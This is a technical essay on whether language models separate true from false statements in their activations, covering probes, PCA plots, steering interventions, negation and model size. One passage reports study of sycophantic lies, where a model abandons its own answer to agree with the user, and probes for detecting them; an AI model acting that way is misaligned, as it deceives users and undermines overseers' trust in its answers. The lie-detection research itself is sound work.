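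*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) compared the two approaches on language model measurements unrelated to truth. In 12,000 datasets where the measurement changed gradually, the dip test never found two peaks, while BIC selected two components in 5,577, all in settings with skew or differences between test items. In 600 datasets with two real states, the dip test found two peaks in only 18, while BIC selected two components in 412. Finding two peaks with the dip test is therefore much stronger evidence of a gap than selecting two components with BIC, but failing to find them is weak evidence against a gap.

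The silhouette coefficient measures how well a given grouping fits the data. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual formula. For a point p, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The coefficient for a dataset is the average of the coefficients for its points. It is near 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, about 0 if they overlap, and negative if points tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

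The silhouette score is a poor test for a gap. If points fill a strip evenly and the strip is cut in the middle, the average silhouette is 0.63 even though there is no gap. The score can also be low when there is a gap. If true and false statements are centered at +1 and −1 along the truth direction, with noise of 0.2 and no variation from topic, the silhouette along that direction alone is about 0.89. Over 4,096 dimensions with the same noise in each, two statements with the same truth value are about 18.1 apart and two with different values about 18.2, so the silhouette drops to 0.006. The gap along the truth direction is unchanged, but noise in the other dimensions dominates the distances.

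One-dimensional tests for a gap have to be applied along a chosen direction. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) proposes splitting the data in half, running k-means with two centres on one half, and applying the dip test to the other half along the line between the centres. Separate halves are needed because a search for the most divided direction would find an apparent gap in any sample. In the truth-and-topic example, this procedure would correctly find a gap, but the gap would be between topics. To test for a gap between true and false statements, one could train a probe on some labelled statements and apply the dip test to its scores on others.

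No published study appears to have done this with truth scores, or to have compared one- and two-component fits on them. Vicidomini came closest, taking the differences between the vectors of paired true and false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B and plotting the statements along the three main directions of these differences. True and false statements formed no distinct clumps. The distance between their centres was about half the spread of the points (0.55 of the spread on CounterFact, 0.51 on TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.48 on a mixture).

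These ratios compare averages with spread and don't measure density. Two of the three directions also carry almost no information about truth. Along the first direction alone, the AUROC on CounterFact was 0.795. If the two classes form equal bell curves, that means D ≈ 1.2 and a single hump. The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact facts correctly, so a lack of clusters there is unsurprising. Vicidomini expects two separate regions for facts that a model knows, but the ratios don't cover the 45 pairs of common facts that could test this.

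## What did the first pictures of true and false statements show?

The idea that true and false statements fall into separate groups comes in large part from the PCA plots in Marks and Tegmark's study. The 2023 version used two of Meta's models, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, and the 2024 revision used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. As further evidence, the study found that probes trained on one dataset often worked on another, and that adding a truth direction to the activations changed whether the model judged statements true or false. Researchers still build on this work. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight probes for truth, lies and deception, one of which is trained, like Marks and Tegmark's, on simple factual statements.

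### Statements built to differ in truth

Marks and Tegmark wrote most of their datasets from templates and borrowed three less tidy ones from other researchers.

| Dataset | Example | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) | One true and one false statement for each large city |
| Spanish vocabulary | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) | Common words with a right or a random translation |
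| Number comparisons | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. (true) | Numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine |
| Negations | The city of Baghdad is not in China. (true) | City and Spanish statements with "not" added |
| Conjunctions and disjunctions | It is the case both that … and that … | Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" |
| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. (true) | Facts about firms |
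| CommonClaim | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. (labelled true) | Claims that GPT-3 wrote and people judged |
| CounterFact | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. (true) | Often obscure facts, each with a false variant |

They took care to remove other differences between the true and false statements. For the false city statements, they drew each wrong country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted Spanish words with several good translations. Each statement in a conjunction was true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), so that about half of the conjunctions were true.

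The tidy datasets therefore contain little variation besides truth that would show up in a PCA plot. The CommonClaim example in the table is more typical of an ordinary collection of claims, as is the doubt about whether its label is right.

### Choosing where to look

Marks and Tegmark chose the layer and position by swapping activation vectors between runs, as in the experiment with Chicago and Toronto. In the 2023 version, one run contained the false statement that the Spanish word "uno" means "floor", and the other contained the true statement that it means "one". Swaps at the end of the statement mattered in layers 7 to 13 of LLaMA-13B and layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the model works out there whether the statement is true, so they took activations from the last layer of each range.

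They read the vectors at the full stop, which avoids clusters such as the one for "China". Vicidomini measured the effect of this choice using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. When both sentences end with a full stop, their vectors at the full stop are identical before the first layer, so AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, AUROC before the first layer averaged 0.534 across six models.

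A single direction also did nearly as well as a probe using the whole vector when activations were taken at the last word instead of the full stop. The probe's lead in AUROC was 0.016 at the last word, compared with 0.094 at the full stop. Vicidomini attributes this to the single direction partly picking up which word had just appeared. Neat clusters in a plot of last-word activations are therefore weak evidence about truth.

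### What the plots showed

Marks and Tegmark ran PCA on the activations and coloured each point by whether its statement was true. In the tidy datasets, true and false statements separated in the plot of the top two components. Marks and Tegmark then discarded the top few components and trained probes on the rest to check whether they held more information about truth. The remaining components held almost no information that a linear probe could use.

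It is harder to tell whether there is a gap between the two colours, because dataset B would also look like two groups in such a plot.

The study contains one piece of weak evidence for a gap between true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark found that many of their training sets did not determine the best threshold for a probe. A gap would explain this, since every threshold inside it would classify the training statements equally well. But a probe with thousands of weights can also find a gap between two groups of statements when the labels are random.

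Marks and Tegmark's public code repository, *geometry of truth*, has scripts that generate the activations for any layer and redraw the figures, so running the dip test on held-out scores would take little extra work.

### What happens when other things vary

The number comparisons show how much the plots depend on the design of the datasets. LLaMA-13B represents the size of a number along a direction, but unevenly, with one and ten much farther apart than fifty and sixty. When Marks and Tegmark included small numbers, the top principal components captured their size.

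Marks and Tegmark therefore kept only the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine and dropped multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers and 1,980 comparisons. They say they did this for the sake of the plots. Even on an evenly spaced scale, narrowing the range from 1–99 to 51–99 would cut the variance in number size to about a quarter. Truth was still not the top component, which seemed to reflect how far apart the two numbers were, regardless of which was larger.

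The company statements formed three clusters, one for each sentence template. A clustering method would have grouped them by template, much as it would group the statements in dataset C by topic.

For plots that combined statements with their negations, Marks and Tegmark first subtracted each dataset's average activation, because otherwise the affirmative and negated statements would have appeared in different parts of the plot. This requires no truth labels, but it does require knowing which dataset each statement came from. A researcher with a mixed collection of questions might not know how to divide it into datasets.

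In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) made similar plots for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model to judge each statement and recorded its activations just before it answered. True and false city statements began to separate at layer 8 and stayed apart through layer 32. On CommonClaim and CounterFact, true and false statements overlapped at every layer. Long and colleagues explain that wording and syntax dominate the top two components when sentences are longer and more varied.

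Gaps in what the model learned may also contribute. With a neutral prompt, it classified 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly, but only 75% of those in CounterFact and 76% of those in CommonClaim. These gaps can't be the whole explanation, though, because probes trained on simple statements still did better than chance on both datasets. The activations contained information about truth that the top two components did not show.

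The plots support the second of the four claims, that true and false statements separate along the directions of greatest variation, but only for narrow datasets. They are compatible with a gap between true and false statements in some of those datasets, but don't establish one. The fourth claim, that truth is the most prominent division, fails for the company statements.

### Truth or probable text?

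Since a language model predicts text, its activations might well separate probable statements from improbable ones. In the tidy datasets, that would look much like separating true from false, because the true statements also tend to be the probable ones. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave each statement was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary.

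These correlations are high enough to explain the plots without any representation of truth. If the log probabilities of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, and the two kinds are equally common, a correlation of r puts the averages

D = 2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations apart. For the Spanish statements D is about 6.1, so text probability alone would produce two groups with an almost empty gap between them. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a simple rule that calls a statement true if its log probability is above the midpoint between the two averages.

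| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 95% |
| Spanish vocabulary | 0.95 | 99.9% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 21% |
| Negated Spanish vocabulary | −0.89 | 3% |

The correlation reverses for negated statements because "not" barely changes which word a model predicts next. LLaMA-13B's top prediction after "China is not a country in" was "Asia", which makes the statement false.

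A PCA plot of the negated statements alone can't show whether the model separates them by truth or by text probability. A component that tracked probability would also separate true from false, but with the sides swapped compared with the un-negated statements, and the sides in a PCA plot are arbitrary. A more useful test is to train a probe on one kind of statement and see whether it works on the other. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth probes often did well on the negated datasets, where a detector of probable text would have got most answers backwards. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more strongly, particularly under negation.

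Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset that varied in probability but had no truth labels. They let LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token. True and false statements separated somewhat along the top components of this dataset, so text probability accounts for part of the pattern. But probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely endings failed to classify true and false statements accurately. Probability and truth also differed in the number comparisons, where LLaMA-13B gave a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

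*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model trained only to predict text may also encode truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a model encodes as false a claim that the moon landing was faked, it can give more probability to a following claim that the Earth is flat. If this explanation is right, the end of a statement is a natural place to encode whether it is true, because the model uses that information to predict the next sentence.

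Even if truth and probability are distinct, probes may detect truth only when the wording is familiar to the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, negation, odd word order and translation into French or Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance could not result from training the probe on different wording. On simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe's AUROC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the model found the wording less probable.

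This suggests that true and false statements separate unusually clearly when the sentences are plain and conventional. It doesn't show that the separation is only a matter of how probable a statement is, because Haller and colleagues compared whole datasets, each with its own true and false statements.

### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether the model uses the truth direction or the direction only correlates with truth. They preferred to estimate the direction by the difference in means, which is the average true vector minus the average false one. This estimate can differ a lot from the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. For example, suppose each statement is represented by two numbers, which are the sum of a truth part and a topic part. The truth part is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. The topic part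 is c × (0.6, 0.8), where c follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and is unrelated to truth.

The difference in means is (2, 0), which is the change that truth makes. But topic also affects the first number, so scores along this direction classify only about 80% of the statements correctly. A probe trained to classify would learn weights proportional to (0.8, −0.6), which cancel out the effect of topic, and would make no errors. But adding that vector to a false statement's activations would change the topic as well as the truth.

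A density test along the difference in means would miss the clear gap in this example. The two groups' average scores along that direction are only 1.7 standard deviations apart, so the combined scores form a single hump, while the trained probe's scores form two spikes with nothing between them.

In practice, the two methods often classify about equally well. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.946 for both on a benchmark for detecting concepts in text, using activations from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

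For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark gave the model Spanish statements to judge and added a truth direction to its activations at the end of each statement, in the layers that the swapping experiment had identified. They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, it would carry the average false statement to the average true one. If d is the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

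(d after the change − d for false statements) / (d for true statements − d for false statements)

A value of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones. Marks and Tegmark also subtracted the direction from true statements and calculated the reverse effect in the same way. The 2023 version gives these results for LLaMA-2-13B:

| Data used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
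|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Trained probe | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Cities and their negations | Trained probe | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Trained probe | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Shifting activations along a direction estimated from statements about cities changed the model's answers about Spanish vocabulary, so its judgements on the two subjects have something in common. In LLaMA-13B, the strongest intervention changed the average answer for true statements from "TRUE" with 77% probability to "FALSE" with 92%. These results don't require a gap between true and false statements, because the intervention moves statements from one average to the other and could work just as well if many statements lay in between.

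Marks and Tegmark took the smaller effects in the rows for likely and unlikely text as further evidence that the model represents more than text probability. That is convincing for the trained probe, which had almost no effect. But the difference in means between likely and unlikely text, which uses no truth labels, achieved 0.68 and 0.59, most of the effect of the direction from city statements. Perhaps likely endings of ordinary sentences are also more often correct, or perhaps the model's true-or-false answers depend partly on how expected a statement sounds. The transfer to negated statements is therefore better evidence that the model separates truth from probability than the intervention is.

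## How does the separation change with model size and layer?

In larger models, a single direction tends to separate true from false across more kinds of statement. Similarly, within one model, the early layers mostly represent wording and the middle layers represent something closer to truth. Both findings come from Marks and Tegmark's comparison of three LLaMA-2 models. Meta released those models in 2023, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still build on its explanation.

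### Number comparisons in three LLaMA-2 models

Marks and Tegmark mixed statements such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" with statements that use "smaller" instead, and ran PCA on them all. In the model with 7 billion parameters, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, so true "larger" statements lay on the same side as false "smaller" ones. In the 70-billion model, true and false statements separated in the same direction for both kinds.

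Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features, f⁺ and f⁻. The feature f⁺ correlates with truth in both datasets, while f⁻ correlates with truth in one and with falsehood in the other. For number comparisons, f⁻ could be whether the first number is larger, which holds for every true "larger" statement and every false "smaller" statement.

The appearance of the plot depends on the salience of each feature. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions, and a and b measure how strongly each one varies. Once each dataset's average has been subtracted, the four kinds of statement lie here:

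| Statement | Position along f⁺ | Position along f⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| "Larger", true | a | b |
| "Larger", false | −a | −b |
| "Smaller", true | a | −b |
| "Smaller", false | −a | b |

The line from false to true runs along (a, b) for "larger" and along (a, −b) for "smaller". The angle θ between the two lines satisfies

cos θ = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

If b is three times a, the angle is 143° and the two datasets separate in nearly opposite directions, as in the 13-billion-parameter model. If a equals b, they separate at right angles. If a is three times b, the angle is 37° and the directions nearly agree, as in the 70-billion model. In the 7-billion model, number words and other surface features presumably vary more than either f⁺ or f⁻.

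A search for two groups would split the statements along whichever feature is more salient, as with truth and topic in the earlier example. On this account, a method without labels would fail on the mixture in the 13-billion-parameter model but could succeed in the 70-billion-parameter one, even if a probe trained with labels did well in both.

The account also predicts when a probe will transfer. A difference-in-means probe trained only on "larger" statements has the direction (2a, 2b), so it scores a true "smaller" statement 2(a² − b²) and a false one −2(a² − b²). If b > a, the probe misclassifies every "smaller" statement. Training on both datasets gives the direction (2a, 0), because the contributions of f⁻ cancel.

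Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better in the two larger models. In those models, probes trained on both "larger" and "smaller" number comparisons did well on Spanish vocabulary with every training method they used, including one that relies on pairs of opposite statements instead of labels. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means method did worse than the others. Probes also transferred better when trained on statements together with their opposites. Adding negated city statements helped mainly with negated Spanish statements. Adding "smaller" statements to "larger" ones helped too, although number comparisons look nothing like most of the test data.

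The effect of adding a truth direction to the activations also changed with model size. The study's 2024 revision repeats the intervention on Spanish statements, using the same scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect).

| Data used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Trained probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
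| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Both kinds of number comparison | Trained probe | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Both kinds of number comparison | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

Directions found from number comparisons influenced the 70-billion-parameter model's answers about Spanish much more than the smaller model's, which fits the idea that the larger model represents truth more generally. The difference-in-means direction from statements about cities is an exception, since it worked at least as well in the smaller model.

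### Later tests of size

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests this more directly, using eight Llama models and six topics. For each topic, the researchers trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. They counted a transfer as successful if AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
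| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 |

An AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success, so the table does not show that the probes worked well. But in the two-feature account, f⁺ overtakes f⁻ at 0.5, so the count roughly measures how often truth is the more salient feature.

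Parameter count alone does not explain the separation. Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B, yet it matched the older 13-billion-parameter model. How many facts a model can produce may matter more. In 14 small models, Vicidomini found that a single direction fell further behind a probe on the whole vector when the model could not produce a larger share of the facts. Vicidomini also gives a reason to distrust trends drawn from a few models. After the layer where truth is most readable, attention and the MLP layers push the signal in opposing directions. This opposition appeared to depend on model size in four models, but it did not follow parameter count across ten.

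Within a model family, truthfulness can usually be detected more accurately in larger models. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) uses a different method, which detects truthfulness from components of the per-position networks. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 78% between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, and from 66% to 70% between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama-2.

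The separation can differ little between models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reached an AUROC above 0.95 within each type of statement. Probes transferred between types in a similar pattern on the 8-billion model. The study also covered sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both models. In the chat versions, AUROC fell to 0.59 for the 8-billion model and 0.62 for the 70-billion model. On this test, post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, made more difference than model size.

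The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters, and all the models of that size are Llamas. The evidence doesn't establish whether the trend continues in the larger open-weight models of 2025 and 2026. Plots, probe scores and interventions suggest that the truth direction becomes more general and more salient as models grow. The gap between true and false statements may also widen, but none of these studies measured how the number of statements between the two groups changes with model size.

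### From early layers to late ones

In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw no separation in the earliest layers. The separation appeared quickly in the early-middle layers, but somewhat later for conjunctions, which require the model to evaluate two statements and combine the results.

For city statements and their negations, the directions separating true from false were opposite in the earliest layers where they appeared, then at right angles, and finally shared. The directions for number comparisons went through the same sequence as model size increased. For the city statements, f⁻ might be what Marks and Tegmark call "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, but "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false. On this interpretation, the model represents the association first and gives more weight to truth in later layers.

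The separation comes from the model's training. As a control, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

The same study looks for the best layer by dividing the variance between the true and false averages by the variance within each class. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio peaks at layer 12, counting from zero. In Llama-2-7B, it has a clear peak only for statements about Spanish vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-70B, the best layer is 33. Ying and colleagues chose the same layer for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct because probes transferred best there.

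Poulis and colleagues showed in April 2026 that looking at only one layer can be misleading. They trained probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, two Llama models and two Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for city statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated city statements was close to 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both the original and the negated statements.

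Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance two directions explained, one that flips with negation and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 0.38 and the stable one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. If we treat these shares as b² and a², the formula above gives an angle between the two lines of separation of about 126° at layer 7 and 90° at layer 12. This change resembles the turn in LLaMA-2-13B. Poulis and colleagues conclude that an influential two-dimensional account of negation, which was based on layer 12, describes a stage in the model's processing and not a general property of truth directions.

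Clusters in early layers can be misleading. Suppose that affirmative statements about cities form two groups at layer 7, one all true and one all false. A researcher who checked only these statements might conclude that the groups reflect truth. If negated statements were added, one group would contain true affirmative statements together with false negated ones.

The best layer also depends on what the model must do to evaluate a statement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truth became readable early for city statements, their negations and conjunctions, but much later for arithmetic and for counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. For counting, the best probe at any layer had an AUROC of about 0.82, well below the 0.92 at which the combined distribution of two equal bell curves starts to show a dip. The AUROC was almost 1 when the list had two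 cities and dropped as soon as it had three. With two, the model can check each city without counting. A probe trained on the two-city statements scored only 0.57 on the five-city ones. All four models had this limit on counting, whatever their size.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

Most studies present a statement on its own. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with the question "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them, taking activations at the colon. For simple statements about cities, the truth directions found this way were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions.

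The angle alone is weak evidence of a different representation. Ying and colleagues point out that the ordinary cosine between two probes treats all dimensions equally, although their activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes may differ mostly in dimensions where nothing varies. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

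cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where u and v are the weights of the two probes. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The transfer results from Poulis and colleagues are better evidence. Probes trained on activations recorded without the question lost accuracy when applied to activations recorded with it. The losses were sharp but confined to certain layers for simple city statements, and large across all layers for counting.

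The question also helped some probes generalize. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to city statements without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. The AUROC of a probe trained on one-operation sums rose from 0.96 to 1.0. In the two Gemma models, by contrast, the question helped mainly when the training statements involved counting.

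In control experiments, replacing the final colon with a full stop barely changed the direction. Keeping the question but removing the word "Answer" gave a direction close to the one for plain statements. Putting random words ("Green table running bright") before the statement and "Answer:" after it shifted the direction by a smaller amount and didn't improve transfer. The full effect therefore seems to require both a request for a judgement and a place to give it.

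A likely reason is that the model is preparing its reply at that point. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2, the last tokens of such a prompt directly encode the coming "TRUE" or "FALSE". Two groups at the word "Answer" could therefore be the statements the model is about to label true and those it is about to label false. The plots by Long and colleagues, in which city statements separated from layer 8 onwards, show activations from this kind of position.

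Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between runs of the largest LLaMA-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. The model appeared to store a summary of the statement at the full stop for statements about cities, but not for those about Spanish words. Weak separation at the full stop might therefore mean only that the model stores the information elsewhere.

### Why training would produce a truth feature

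A language model isn't told during pretraining which statements are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that a model learns to track truth anyway because true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false ones near other false ones.

Evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. Of the 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% were false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

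This is weak support because the correlation between the labels of two events in the same article is only about 0.02. The labels also record whether an article presents an event as having happened, rather than whether its statements are true. An accurate report that a planned strike did not take place therefore contains an event labeled "false" without making a false statement.

The researchers then built an artificial language in which the incentive is much stronger. Each text consists of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the texts, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random. A model that has memorised the facts and can tell which kind of text it is reading predicts the last attribute better. With many possible attributes, the saving is

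H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

This is 1 bit if half the texts are true, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

A model with a single layer can use this by comparing the attribute it expects with the one it sees. Its attention layer adds up contributions from the subject and the attribute. If the attribute is correct, the contributions largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector than a wrong attribute would. The model then normalises the vector by dividing it by its length. Every vector contains a fixed component that marks the token's position, and dividing by a smaller length leaves this component larger for true statements. If all the contributions have strength 1, for example, the component is 1/√2, or 0.71, for every true statement and 1/√6, or 0.41, for every false one. Before normalisation, no flat boundary separates true statements from false ones.

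In this idealised model, truth therefore takes only two values, with a gap between them. A statement counts as "true" if it gives the attribute most often paired with the subject in training, so a misconception that people repeat often enough would also count as true.

When the researchers trained all parts of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, it learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 texts. At about 7,500 batches, a linear probe abruptly became able to read truth from its activations. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement. A higher share of true texts delayed the second phase, which never happened when there were no false texts. Small models trained on English sentences from CounterFact, paired so that both were true or both were false, went through the same two phases.

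Existing language models behave partly as the hypothesis predicts. The probability that Llama-3-8B assigned to the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The test used facts about which language a person speaks, and on these a linear probe was more than 95% accurate in all the middle and late layers. If the probe's scores for true and false statements each follow a bell curve, that accuracy implies a marked dip between the two groups, but only for this type of fact.

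The two phases are harder to see in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The researchers tested whether the model could complete facts from CounterFact and whether a probe could classify the preceding statements as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
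| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The probe improved while the model was still memorising facts, perhaps because training kept introducing new ones. Even at the end of training, the AUROC was so low that if the scores for true and false statements formed two equal bell curves, their combined distribution would show no dip. The researchers found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The truth signal built up gradually over many layers, so the mechanism that produces a clean gap in the one-layer model probably doesn't explain the separation in this larger model.

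## Do all true statements fall into the same cluster?

True statements about cities could form one cluster and true sums another, far from the first. A probe could still be accurate on each kind. But someone with only a few labels, all from easy statements, needs a boundary learned from those statements to classify hard ones correctly too. Negation is the simplest test of whether a boundary generalizes this way, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth value and changes little else.

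### Negation splits the true statements in two

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements to read truth from activations, and the method of Burns and colleagues, which does this without labels. Both failed to generalise in basic ways. The results came from LLaMA 30b, one of Meta's first language models, according to Levinstein and Herrmann's blog post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. According to Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, changes such as adding negation reduce accuracy by roughly 20%.

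*Probing the Geometry of Truth* disputes that the probing methods caused the poor transfer to negated statements. It found that transfer depended mainly on the model. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice among four kinds of probe made little difference.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, gave a geometric explanation in 2024. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. Along one direction, the general one, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, the polarity-dependent one, the sides swap. If we add a term for the effect of the word "not" itself, a statement's activation vector is roughly

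x = m + p·c·r + τ·a·g + τ·p·b·q

where m is the average vector, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors g (general), q (polarity-dependent) and r (presence of "not") are perpendicular and have length 1, and a, b and c are their strengths. This gives four groups:

| Statement | Truth | Position along g | Position along q |
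|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | a | b |
| Paris is in Japan. | False | −a | −b |
| Paris is not in Japan. | True | a | −b |
| Paris is not in France. | False | −a | b |

The arrangement is the same as for "larger" and "smaller" in the number comparisons. Position along q shows whether the city and the country are closely associated, rather than whether the statement contains "not".

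The arrangement explains the failed transfer, because if b is larger than a, a probe trained only on affirmative statements labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

The two true groups are 2b apart along q, while "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are 2a apart along g. The effect of "not" adds the same amount to both distances, so a true affirmative statement is closer to the true negated statements than to the false negated ones only if a is larger than b. If the four groups are compact and equally common, a search for two groups will divide the statements by truth if a is the largest of the three values, by association if b is, and by the presence of "not" if c is. In the last two cases, half the statements in each group will be true.

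If a were zero, even a linear probe trained with labels would fail. The four groups would lie at the corners of a rectangle, with the two true groups at opposite corners, and no flat boundary can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If a is small but positive and there is little noise, a linear probe can separate true from false statements perfectly, but the true statements still don't form a single cluster. There would be four clusters, each containing only true or only false statements, and each would need its own label.

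Vicidomini measured this geometry in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each fact written in all four forms. The direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, meaning that the false statement scored higher than the true one in about 92% of negated pairs. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, so b is about 1.6 times a by the formula for number comparisons. The true affirmative statements in this model are therefore closer to the false negated statements than to the true negated ones. Even along the general direction, there may be hardly any gap between true and false statements. If the scores of the two classes follow equal bell curves, an AUROC of 0.954 means that the density of statements at the boundary is about 93% of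 the density at either class's average.

Vicidomini also tested a method that uses no polarity labels. It takes pairs of statements that differ only in truth, subtracts one vector from the other, and finds the direction in which these differences are largest overall. It doesn't matter which statement in a pair is true, because reversing a difference leaves it on the same line. When affirmative and negated pairs were mixed, the direction it found had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction and only 0.157 with the general one.

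The equation predicts this result. The affirmative differences run along ag + bq and the negated ones along ag − bq, so the leading direction is q whenever b is larger than a. Anyone who took q for the truth direction would misclassify either every negated statement or every affirmative one. The method also had an advantage over a search through unsorted statements, because someone had already paired each true statement with a false one.

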